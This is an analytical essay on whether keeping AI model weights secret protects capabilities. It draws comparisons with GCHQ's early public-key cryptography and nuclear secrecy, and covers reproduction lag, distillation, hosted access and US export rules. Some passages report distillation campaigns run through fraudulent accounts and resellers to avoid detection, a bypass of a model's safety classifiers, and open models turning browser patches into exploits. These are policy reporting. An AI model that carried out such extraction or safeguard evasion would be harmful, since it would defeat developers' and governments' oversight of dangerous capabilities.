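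In the 1960s, the British armed forces had trouble supplying the shared keys that traditional encryption needs. James Ellis, who worked for the intelligence agency GCHQ, thought it obvious that these keys were necessary. He changed his mind, he writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, after coming across a wartime report from the American company Bell Telephone. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. The recipient could subtract the noise afterwards, having created it, but an eavesdropper couldn't. One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether written messages could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it was possible in principle.

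GCHQ kept Ellis's paper of January 1970 secret. Ellis was weak in number theory, so he left the practical methods to colleagues. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) proposed one based on multiplying two large prime numbers, and Malcolm Williamson devised others.

Williamson's simplest method lets two people agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. One of them secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the sixth power and sends the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 15. The other secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 11. The first person then raises 11 to the sixth power, the second raises 15 to the seventh, and both divide by 17 and get a remainder of 8. An eavesdropper who knows 3, 17, 15 and 11 could find the 8 by trying every possible secret number. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long,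 no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time.

Two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, suggested the general idea earlier in 1976 and published the same exchange that November. In April 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described what was essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the general idea and three and a half years ahead on Cocks's version.

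According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts accept GCHQ's claim to the invention, even though it came two decades late.

The British and American methods weren't identical. RSA's users can choose a number that Cocks had fixed, and Diffie and Hellman required a prime number where Williamson did not. Ellis calls the differences between Cocks's method and RSA superficial. The academics only needed to find a method that worked, so they didn't have to reproduce GCHQ's papers.

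### Why people find the same facts

The properties of uranium and prime numbers are the same for everyone who investigates them, so one group can independently discover a fact that another has kept secret. This becomes more likely as related discoveries are published.

Ord (2022) gives an example in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other, and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. Lev Landau had the same idea independently in the Soviet Union the next year. According to Ord, they were the only two people to do so in six years. In January 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then realised, within about a week of one another, that a chain reaction might be possible.

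People can also overlook a fact for years. German scientists never corrected their wrong measurement of graphite. Soviet physicists considered only one way of arranging the uranium and wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched fuel. They found a better arrangement almost immediately in 1943, after their spies reported that the British and Americans were managing without enrichment. Keeping a fact secret can therefore be worthwhile when rivals have made a mistake or don't know there is anything to find.

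Secrecy can attract attention. In 1940 the Soviets inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from scientific journals.

### The argument about weights

People who think weights are different could argue as follows:

1. Facts of physics and mathematics are available to anyone able to investigate them, so keeping one secret protects it only until somebody else finds it.
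2. The weights of a large model result from a particular set of training data, random starting values and an enormous calculation.
3. Nobody knows a way to obtain those numbers without copying them or carrying out a calculation of similar size.
4. Keeping weights secret therefore protects them even from clever people who know all the relevant science.

RAND's study of how to protect weights, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says that weights "uniquely represent" the result of many expensive steps, including computing, data preparation and improvements to algorithms.

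The argument doesn't apply to very small models. Anyone who knows that the 2 km taxi ride cost 5 and the 1 km ride cost 3 can find the weights with school algebra. The extra kilometre added 2 to the fare, so the rate is 2 per kilometre and the fixed charge is 1. The training program would reach the same answer from any reasonable starting point, because only one pair of weights fits both rides.

A large language model has no such formula, and many different files work equally well. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 specialised blocks and a part that chooses between them. If an engineer shuffled the blocks and updated that part to match, the numbers in the file would be arranged differently, but the model would behave identically. The number of possible orders has more than 2,200 digits. Which file a developer ends up with depends partly on the random starting values, so even Moonshot would get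 different weights if it trained the model again from new starting values.

Nobody can work out a trained model's weights by reasoning because the calculation is too long. Training is only arithmetic, so a person with the data, the code and the starting values could in principle do it. But pre-training Kimi K2, the smaller predecessor, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take nearly 10¹⁷ years at one operation a second. A rival with enough chips can do a calculation of that length.

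### Is there a shorter route?

Nobody has proved that there is no shorter route to the weights. Cryptographers also rely on unproven assumptions of this kind. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson warned that his method was secure only as long as no one discovered a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem, and added that any encryption must depend on something similar. But the assumption about weights has had much less scrutiny than the problems behind public-key cryptography, which mathematicians have spent decades trying to solve.

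One possible shortcut is to query a hosted model and calculate its weights from the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites *Stealing part of a production language model*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Recovering part of a model is far from recovering all of it, which nobody has publicly shown how to do with a large commercial model. Still, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists protection against attempts to reproduce weights this way as an unsolved problem.

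Someone might also find a way to train with much less computation. At present, doubling both the number of weights and the amount of data roughly quadruples the computation, because each piece of data affects calculations throughout the model. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this "brute force" and predicts that researchers will find something more efficient. It argues that each piece of data adds only a little information to the model, so the work of processing it shouldn't have to grow in proportion to the model's size. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't offer a method. A more efficient method would also produce new weights, not the ones a company had kept secret, but keeping those secret would do the company little good if the new weights did the same work.

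### When the exact numbers matter

Most people who want a model want it for what it can do. OpenAI kept the weights of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on its own servers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which has different weights. R1 outperformed o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. On a frequently updated set of coding problems, R1 solved 65.9 per cent and o1 solved 63.4 per cent. DeepSeek may have chosen comparisons that favoured R1, but R1 would still have been good enough for most users with slightly worse results.

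The most serious objection to the argument about weights is that a rival can build a similar model without them. Keeping o1's weights secret prevented people from copying o1, but it didn't prevent DeepSeek from producing a model with similar abilities. The exact weights matter little to a well-funded rival, though they do matter to someone who wants the ability without paying for training, or who wants to study that particular model's weaknesses.

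Spies and banks kept secrets that nobody could deduce, such as passwords and cipher keys, long before model weights existed. In Williamson's exchange, anyone might rediscover the method, but an outsider couldn't work out from general knowledge that one person had picked 6. Unlike weights, a key has no substitute, because a different key won't open the same message. Keeping a good key secret therefore protects a message much more completely than keeping weights secret protects a model's abilities.

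Two people who examine the same program can find the same flaw and write equivalent exploits. Nobody could deduce the genome of a natural virus from general biology, but anyone with a sample and a sequencing machine can read it. A laboratory that sequences a virus therefore can't keep the genome secret unless it also controls the samples. An AI company doesn't have this problem, because no copy of its model exists in nature.

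### Ideas about training behave like older secrets

Developers keep algorithmic insights secret as well as weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that leading companies increasingly withhold how they make their best models, which protects their profits and slows the spread of new abilities to rival countries. But a person can explain an insight in a conversation, and an engineer who changes jobs inevitably takes it along. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. He was asking for government help against Chinese spies, so he had a reason to emphasise the secrets' value, but his description of their size is believable.

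The record of nuclear espionage suggests that such secrets don't last. One Soviet estimate put the documents spies obtained from the bomb programmes at 10,000 typewritten pages. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 30 megabytes, or roughly one fifty-thousandth the size of Kimi K3's weights. Ord says historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. He expects that even if an AI group matched the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

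Ord presents this as a guess and acknowledges the main objection, that only the Soviets spied so successfully. They had extensive networks and many sympathisers among scientists. He replies that belief in open technology could motivate leakers today. Commercial rivals can also hire a company's staff, while the Soviets could not easily hire Oppenheimer's staff.

Reasoning models show how a training method can be rediscovered without a leak. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek published a recipe for R1 that also relied on reinforcement learning and produced similar results.

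Some American officials dispute that DeepSeek did this independently. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that he couldn't be 100 per cent sure R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples. However, other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that the method was good enough without those examples.

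Since OpenAI hasn't published its method, outsiders can't tell how closely the two methods match. As with Cocks's method and RSA, they may differ in detail and still do the same job. OpenAI had also given rivals a considerable hint by showing that the approach worked. Ord considers the feasibility of the atomic bomb one of its most important secrets, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima confirmed that such a bomb could be built.

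Precedents from the nuclear and encryption disputes therefore fit insights better than weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, lists several of them, including the born-secret doctrine and export controls, as possible templates for protecting insights. It also suggests that developers neglect the risk of insights being stolen more than the risk of weights being stolen. But if Mark and Scher are right that the law protects a researcher's explanation more strongly than a weight file, restricting insights would be harder to reconcile with free speech than restricting weights.

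In early debates about openness, some people assumed that AI would consist entirely of such insights. Scott Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained them to run a leading laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening because people who download weights can use a model but not improve it.

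That is too strong, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, and Alexander himself says that people could retrain an open model to hack. But he is right that having the weights isn't enough to build the next, more capable model, which takes insights and a great deal of computing. Leaked insights reduce the computing needed. If Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency is accurate, a rival that applied the same changes could match a model built the old way with about 40 per cent of the computing, without access to Moonshot's weights.

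## How soon others reproduce the same capability

Even if nobody steals a model's weights, keeping them secret denies others its capabilities only until another developer builds an equally capable model. The reproduction lag is the time between a capability first appearing in one developer's model and appearing in another's. In recent measurements, the lag for open-weight models is roughly four to seven months. Some people conclude that restricting weights is pointless, while others conclude that a few months is long enough to repair the defences a new model threatens.

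### What secrecy buys

Suppose a developer trains a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks, and keeps the weights private. If a thief publishes the weights after two months, secrecy has delayed public access to the capability by two months. If the weights never leak, the delay lasts until another developer publishes an equivalent model. This reproduction lag is therefore the longest delay that perfect security can achieve.

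How long others take to reproduce a capability depends on whose model counts as equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network about a month after Anthropic's Mythos Preview first did. But OpenAI also keeps its weights private and can close a criminal's account. For a rule about publishing weights, the most important lag is the time between the first closed model with a capability and the first open-weight one.

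The time others take to reproduce a capability has varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which analyzes scores on a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek's R1 followed the preview of OpenAI's o1 by only four months.

### Three routes to the same ability

A rival can reproduce a model by spending what its developer spent, but few have the money. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even a rival that knew the whole method would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

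Later developers can save money by starting from weights that others have published. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter essay, repeats an explanation its author heard for the speed of Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others do their own post-training. If this hearsay is right, each open release shortens the wait for the next one, and restricting publication would slow down developers as well as users.

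Others can also reproduce a capability by training more cheaply, either by inventing better methods or by copying the leader's. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute.

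Epoch AI doubts that cheaper methods let poor developers catch up with rich ones, because rich developers can also copy ideas and can afford more experiments. That conclusion is about who builds the best model, but a government worried about one dangerous ability has a harder problem, because the ability stays the same while methods improve. A developer that is always a year behind the leader will still acquire that ability a year after the leader does.

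The third route is distillation.

### How distillation works

A competitor of the taxi firm could ask the firm's hosted model to price a thousand journeys, then train its own two-weight model on those prices. It would end up with the firm's tariff without using data from any real rides.

With language models, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to give a higher probability to each token of those replies. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student learns to reason in similar steps. The teacher can also score the student's attempts, and the training software can use the scores as rewards.

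Distillation takes little data compared with pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. But a small student model can't reproduce all of the original model's ability. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. The larger student was somewhat further behind on graduate-level science questions, scoring 62.1 per cent against R1's 71.5.

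Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though it calls this guess weak. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. A model probably still needs a great deal of its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

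In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

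Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within a day. These details are specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them.

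The alleged campaigns differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. MiniMax's total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's is below the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1, so judging by volume alone, the campaign probably contributed little to the company's progress.

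Anthropic loses money if rivals can copy Claude's abilities cheaply. It also supports export controls on chips. Critics cite Chinese progress as proof that those controls have failed, but Anthropic argues that much of this progress comes from distillation.

The US government made a narrower accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, claimed to have information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to the Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also described an internal Moonshot platform for switching between access methods to avoid detection. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions and said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on Chinese ones.

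Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected that the officials had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that others doubted the accusation because Fable had come out so shortly before K3. Fable is therefore unlikely to be the source of most of K3's abilities, since pre-training would have had to start much earlier. The timing doesn't rule out a final round of fine-tuning on Fable's replies, which could take days or weeks.

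Some evidence points the other way. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, statistically analysed replies from Moonshot AI's K3 and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude. That text could have come from distillation, or from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted on the web.

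Moonshot had not responded publicly when Hamit wrote, and later denied the accusation. The Chinese government had already rejected similar complaints. Moonshot risks sanctions, and an admission would undermine its claim to have found better training methods. The officials accusing it want to protect American companies' sales and justify the chip controls. Researchers who work with Chinese open models also have a stake, because sanctions could cut off their access.

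None of these accusations involves Moonshot obtaining Anthropic's weights. If distillation did help to build K3, keeping the weights secret didn't prevent it. Otherwise, Moonshot got close to the leading models by its own efforts, and secrecy protected Anthropic's lead only for as long as those efforts took.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into a single number. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which no available model was significantly better on the index. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months.

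The comparison favours open models. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, with a margin of uncertainty from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, scored 153.5. The uncertainty is too large to be confident that K2.6 was the weaker model. If an open model needed a higher central score to count as having caught up, the average lag would be six months.

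The size of the gap suggests a lag nearer the top of that range. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step network attack, over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

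AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task. It also warns against inferring the lag for other capabilities from hacking tests alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

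Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two later figures, from September and October.

| Source | What it tested | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
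| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Assembling furniture, from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was shrinking. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so this isn't good evidence that the gap has started to grow again.

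The figures based on public benchmarks are probably too low, because developers of open models seem to tune them harder for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would be closer to eight. The private tests may overstate the gap a little, because the companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

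These measurements also cover only gaps that open models have already closed. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on a different index, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure could not be used to predict how long an open model would take to reach that score. AISI likewise declines to predict when open models will match the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 did not match it in July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its ability to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but could not do the hardest part.

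### From falling costs to years

All these followers could spend millions of dollars on a training run. To estimate how long a poorer group would have to wait, let C be what the original model cost to train, B the group's budget, and g the factor by which the cost of reaching the same ability falls each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. The group can afford it when C/gᵗ = B, which rearranges to

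t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g)

If a model cost $100 million (C) and a group has $1 million (B), C/B is 100. If the cost falls to a third each year, it will be about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four. The group can afford it after 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Who estimates it | Wait if C/B = 10 | Wait if C/B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
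| 6 | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Aaron Scher, December 2025, lower figure | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | Aaron Scher, December 2025, higher figure | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues examined models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The requirement therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their measure covers pre-training and leaves out most of what post-training adds. Epoch AI based its estimate of about 6 a year on a wider range of benchmarks.

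Scher is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he tracked the least computation that any model had needed to reach each level of ability. That minimum fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement gave 60-fold. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. His method picks out the most efficient followers, including any that distilled a leading model or tuned their own models for the benchmarks, so his figures may be right for a developer catching up under present conditions but far too high for one with no leading model to copy.

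Estimates of g measure savings in computation, but the price of computation also falls. If hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, a threefold annual saving in computation becomes a 4.3-fold annual saving in money, and the wait shrinks from 4.2 years to 3.2. However, the formula leaves out what a follower spends on experiments before its final run.

A smooth rate of decline in the compute needed is also a poor guide to the months after a breakthrough that others can copy. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Even if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, a tenfold saving would take nearly seven months, but R1 came four months after o1's preview. DeepSeek may have had a head start as well as OpenAI's hint.

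The formula matters to a group with $1 million only if no richer follower publishes its weights. If Moonshot or Z.ai publishes weights with the same capability, the group can download them after a few months. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before, so the group may soon not need to rent servers.

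### Is a delay of months worth having?

A lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, or GCHQ's lead of three and a half years with its practical method of public-key encryption. Also, only one more government had the bomb after the Soviet test, whereas once an open-weight model matches a closed one, anyone who can run it has comparable abilities. People who cite the slow spread of nuclear weapons therefore imply that keeping weights secret gives more protection than it recently has.

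A delay can still be useful even if others eventually reproduce the capability. If developers withhold every new generation of models, defenders with access to the best models always stay some months ahead of the public. People who call restriction pointless tend to overlook this because they treat it as a single postponement of something inevitable. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that defenders' models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as public models can.

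AISI calls this interval preparation time, and defenders seem to use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos Preview appeared, which suggests that people were using AI to find and report flaws on a large scale.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Browser makers publish the corrected code before most users get the update, and that code reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Whether months are enough therefore depends on how quickly updates reach users. A browser that updates itself every few weeks is much better protected than old hospital equipment.

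The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes people who disagree about who benefits from open-weight models. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his example is fair, because a restriction would also take tools from defenders who can't get a closed model. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

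Papadatos is right about hospitals, which is a reason to value extra months if somebody uses them to update the hospitals' software. The case for delay is weaker for fraud and persuasion, which no patch can fix, and for biological attacks, because vaccines and laboratory safeguards usually take more than six months. A short delay would mostly postpone those harms rather than prevent them, though postponing them still has some benefit.

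### If leading models were no longer sold

The measured lags come from a period when anyone could buy access to most leading models, and trailing developers could study them, distil them and build on earlier open releases. If developers stopped selling and publishing their best models, the lags would probably grow.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from losing distillation. If distillation cuts a follower's training cost to a third, losing it adds ln(3) ÷ ln(g) years to the wait, which is one year at g = 3, about seven months at g = 6 and about three months at g = 60. The true delay could be longer, because the higher values of g already include some of the benefit of distillation and would fall without it.

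Developers who kept their best models to themselves could also use them to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thinks this advantage is modest so far but could become large within a few years.

Followers would still catch up eventually, because none of this stops them from training models or hiring each other's staff. The academics who came close to matching AlphaFold 2 in seven months mostly had to work out the method themselves. Every leading developer would also have to hold back, because others could distill the model of any developer that kept selling. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how long the lag had become, because Epoch AI and AISI can compare only the models they can test.

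## Using a model without possessing its weights

A developer can answer millions of questions with a model and still hold the only copy of its weights, although selling this access also lets rivals distil the model. Holders of earlier secrets could not let others use them without revealing them. Explaining a bomb design, for example, gives it away. Hosted access is therefore an alternative to publication and secrecy. It also gives governments a way to cut off use of a model, as the United States did in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter and the company shut off two models worldwide within hours.

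### What a host can do that a publisher can't

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that developers let people use powerful models while limiting what they can do with them. Developers would also have to stop people from escaping those limits by altering or reconstructing the model. Shevlane thought this would work best when the model runs on the developer's servers, since people can tamper with software on their own machines.

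Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products that people can use without possessing the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. A developer that publishes weights can't give users different access in this way, because the classifiers aren't part of the weights.

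A host can also see what people do with its model and respond. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. When researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass them, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. It says the classifier stops that technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

These controls have drawbacks for users. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the rule on keeping data has "real costs" with customers. The company deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and the new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

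### Locked data rooms and borrowed fuel

Statistics offices let people use sensitive material without possessing it long before AI companies did. Approved researchers can analyse confidential tax or health records in a secure facility, but they can't take the records away, and staff check the results before releasing them.

The results can still reveal the records. Suppose a researcher asks for the total pay of a firm's 20 employees, which is $800,000, and then for the total excluding the director, which is $700,000. Neither answer states anyone's salary, but the difference shows that the director earns $100,000. Distillation likewise uses many harmless-looking answers to reproduce abilities that the host didn't mean to share. Staff at a statistics office can refuse the second request because they deal with few researchers and know who they are, but a company with hundreds of millions of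 users has to leave most such decisions to software.

Nuclear suppliers have tried something similar with reactor fuel. Russia provides the fuel for Iran's power station at Bushehr, and under an agreement signed in 2005 Iran must return it after use, because spent fuel contains plutonium. Iran gets electricity without keeping the plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Hosted access is more secure, since Iran has the fuel on its own territory for years and could refuse to return it, while a model's users never hold the weights. But users can still get something dangerous from a hosted model, such as a working exploit, while a power station supplies only electricity. Iran also justifies enriching its own uranium by arguing that it can't depend on foreign suppliers.

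Encryption is poorly suited to hosting. A company that encrypted messages for its customers could also read them, which defeats the purpose for anyone hiding from that company or its government. Exploits are more like model weights in this respect, because a hacker for hire can attack a client's target without handing over the program. The ability to use a model without possessing it therefore distinguishes weights more clearly from bomb designs and ciphers than from exploits.

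### Export rules for things that change hands

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover both goods and "technology", which means information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using a controlled item. A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when somebody shares the technology in speech or writing. BIS calls a release to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague on a temporary visa, the designs count as exported to France.

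Material is exempt if it is published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. This exemption protects free speech and spares officials from licensing things that anyone can already get.

These rules give odd results for models.

| What happens | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sends its private weights to a customer in Paris | The weights | Yes |
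| A French engineer in California copies a company's private weights | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer in Paris puts a question to a hosted model | An answer | Disputed |
| A company publishes its weights for anyone to download | The weights | No, published material is exempt |

A user in Paris can download a published model, with all its abilities and no supervision, without anyone needing a licence, while the same user's question to a supervised model might require one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives a practical reason for this difference, which is that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. But the rules therefore bear most heavily on the developers who kept control.

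### The short life of ECCN 4E091

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models to BIS's control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The control had a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, over thirty times the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2, and exempted published weights.

The E in the classification number puts weights in the list's technology group, while software has a D. This mattered because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled code, which weights otherwise resemble. If BIS had classed weights as compiled software, a foreign engineer in California could have copied them without that counting as a deemed export.

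The entry would have done little about hosted use. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers, so a control on weights doesn't affect ordinary users. It does affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom may be needed to fix whatever worries the government.

In May 2025, BIS announced only that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). People usually describe this as the Trump administration rescinding the rule, but the formal removal of 4E091 took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The entry was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the administration first used export law against an AI model.

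### The order of 12 June

Early in June 2026 the White House chose a voluntary system for reviewing leading models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere, or providing them to any foreign person "wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

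The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not American users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

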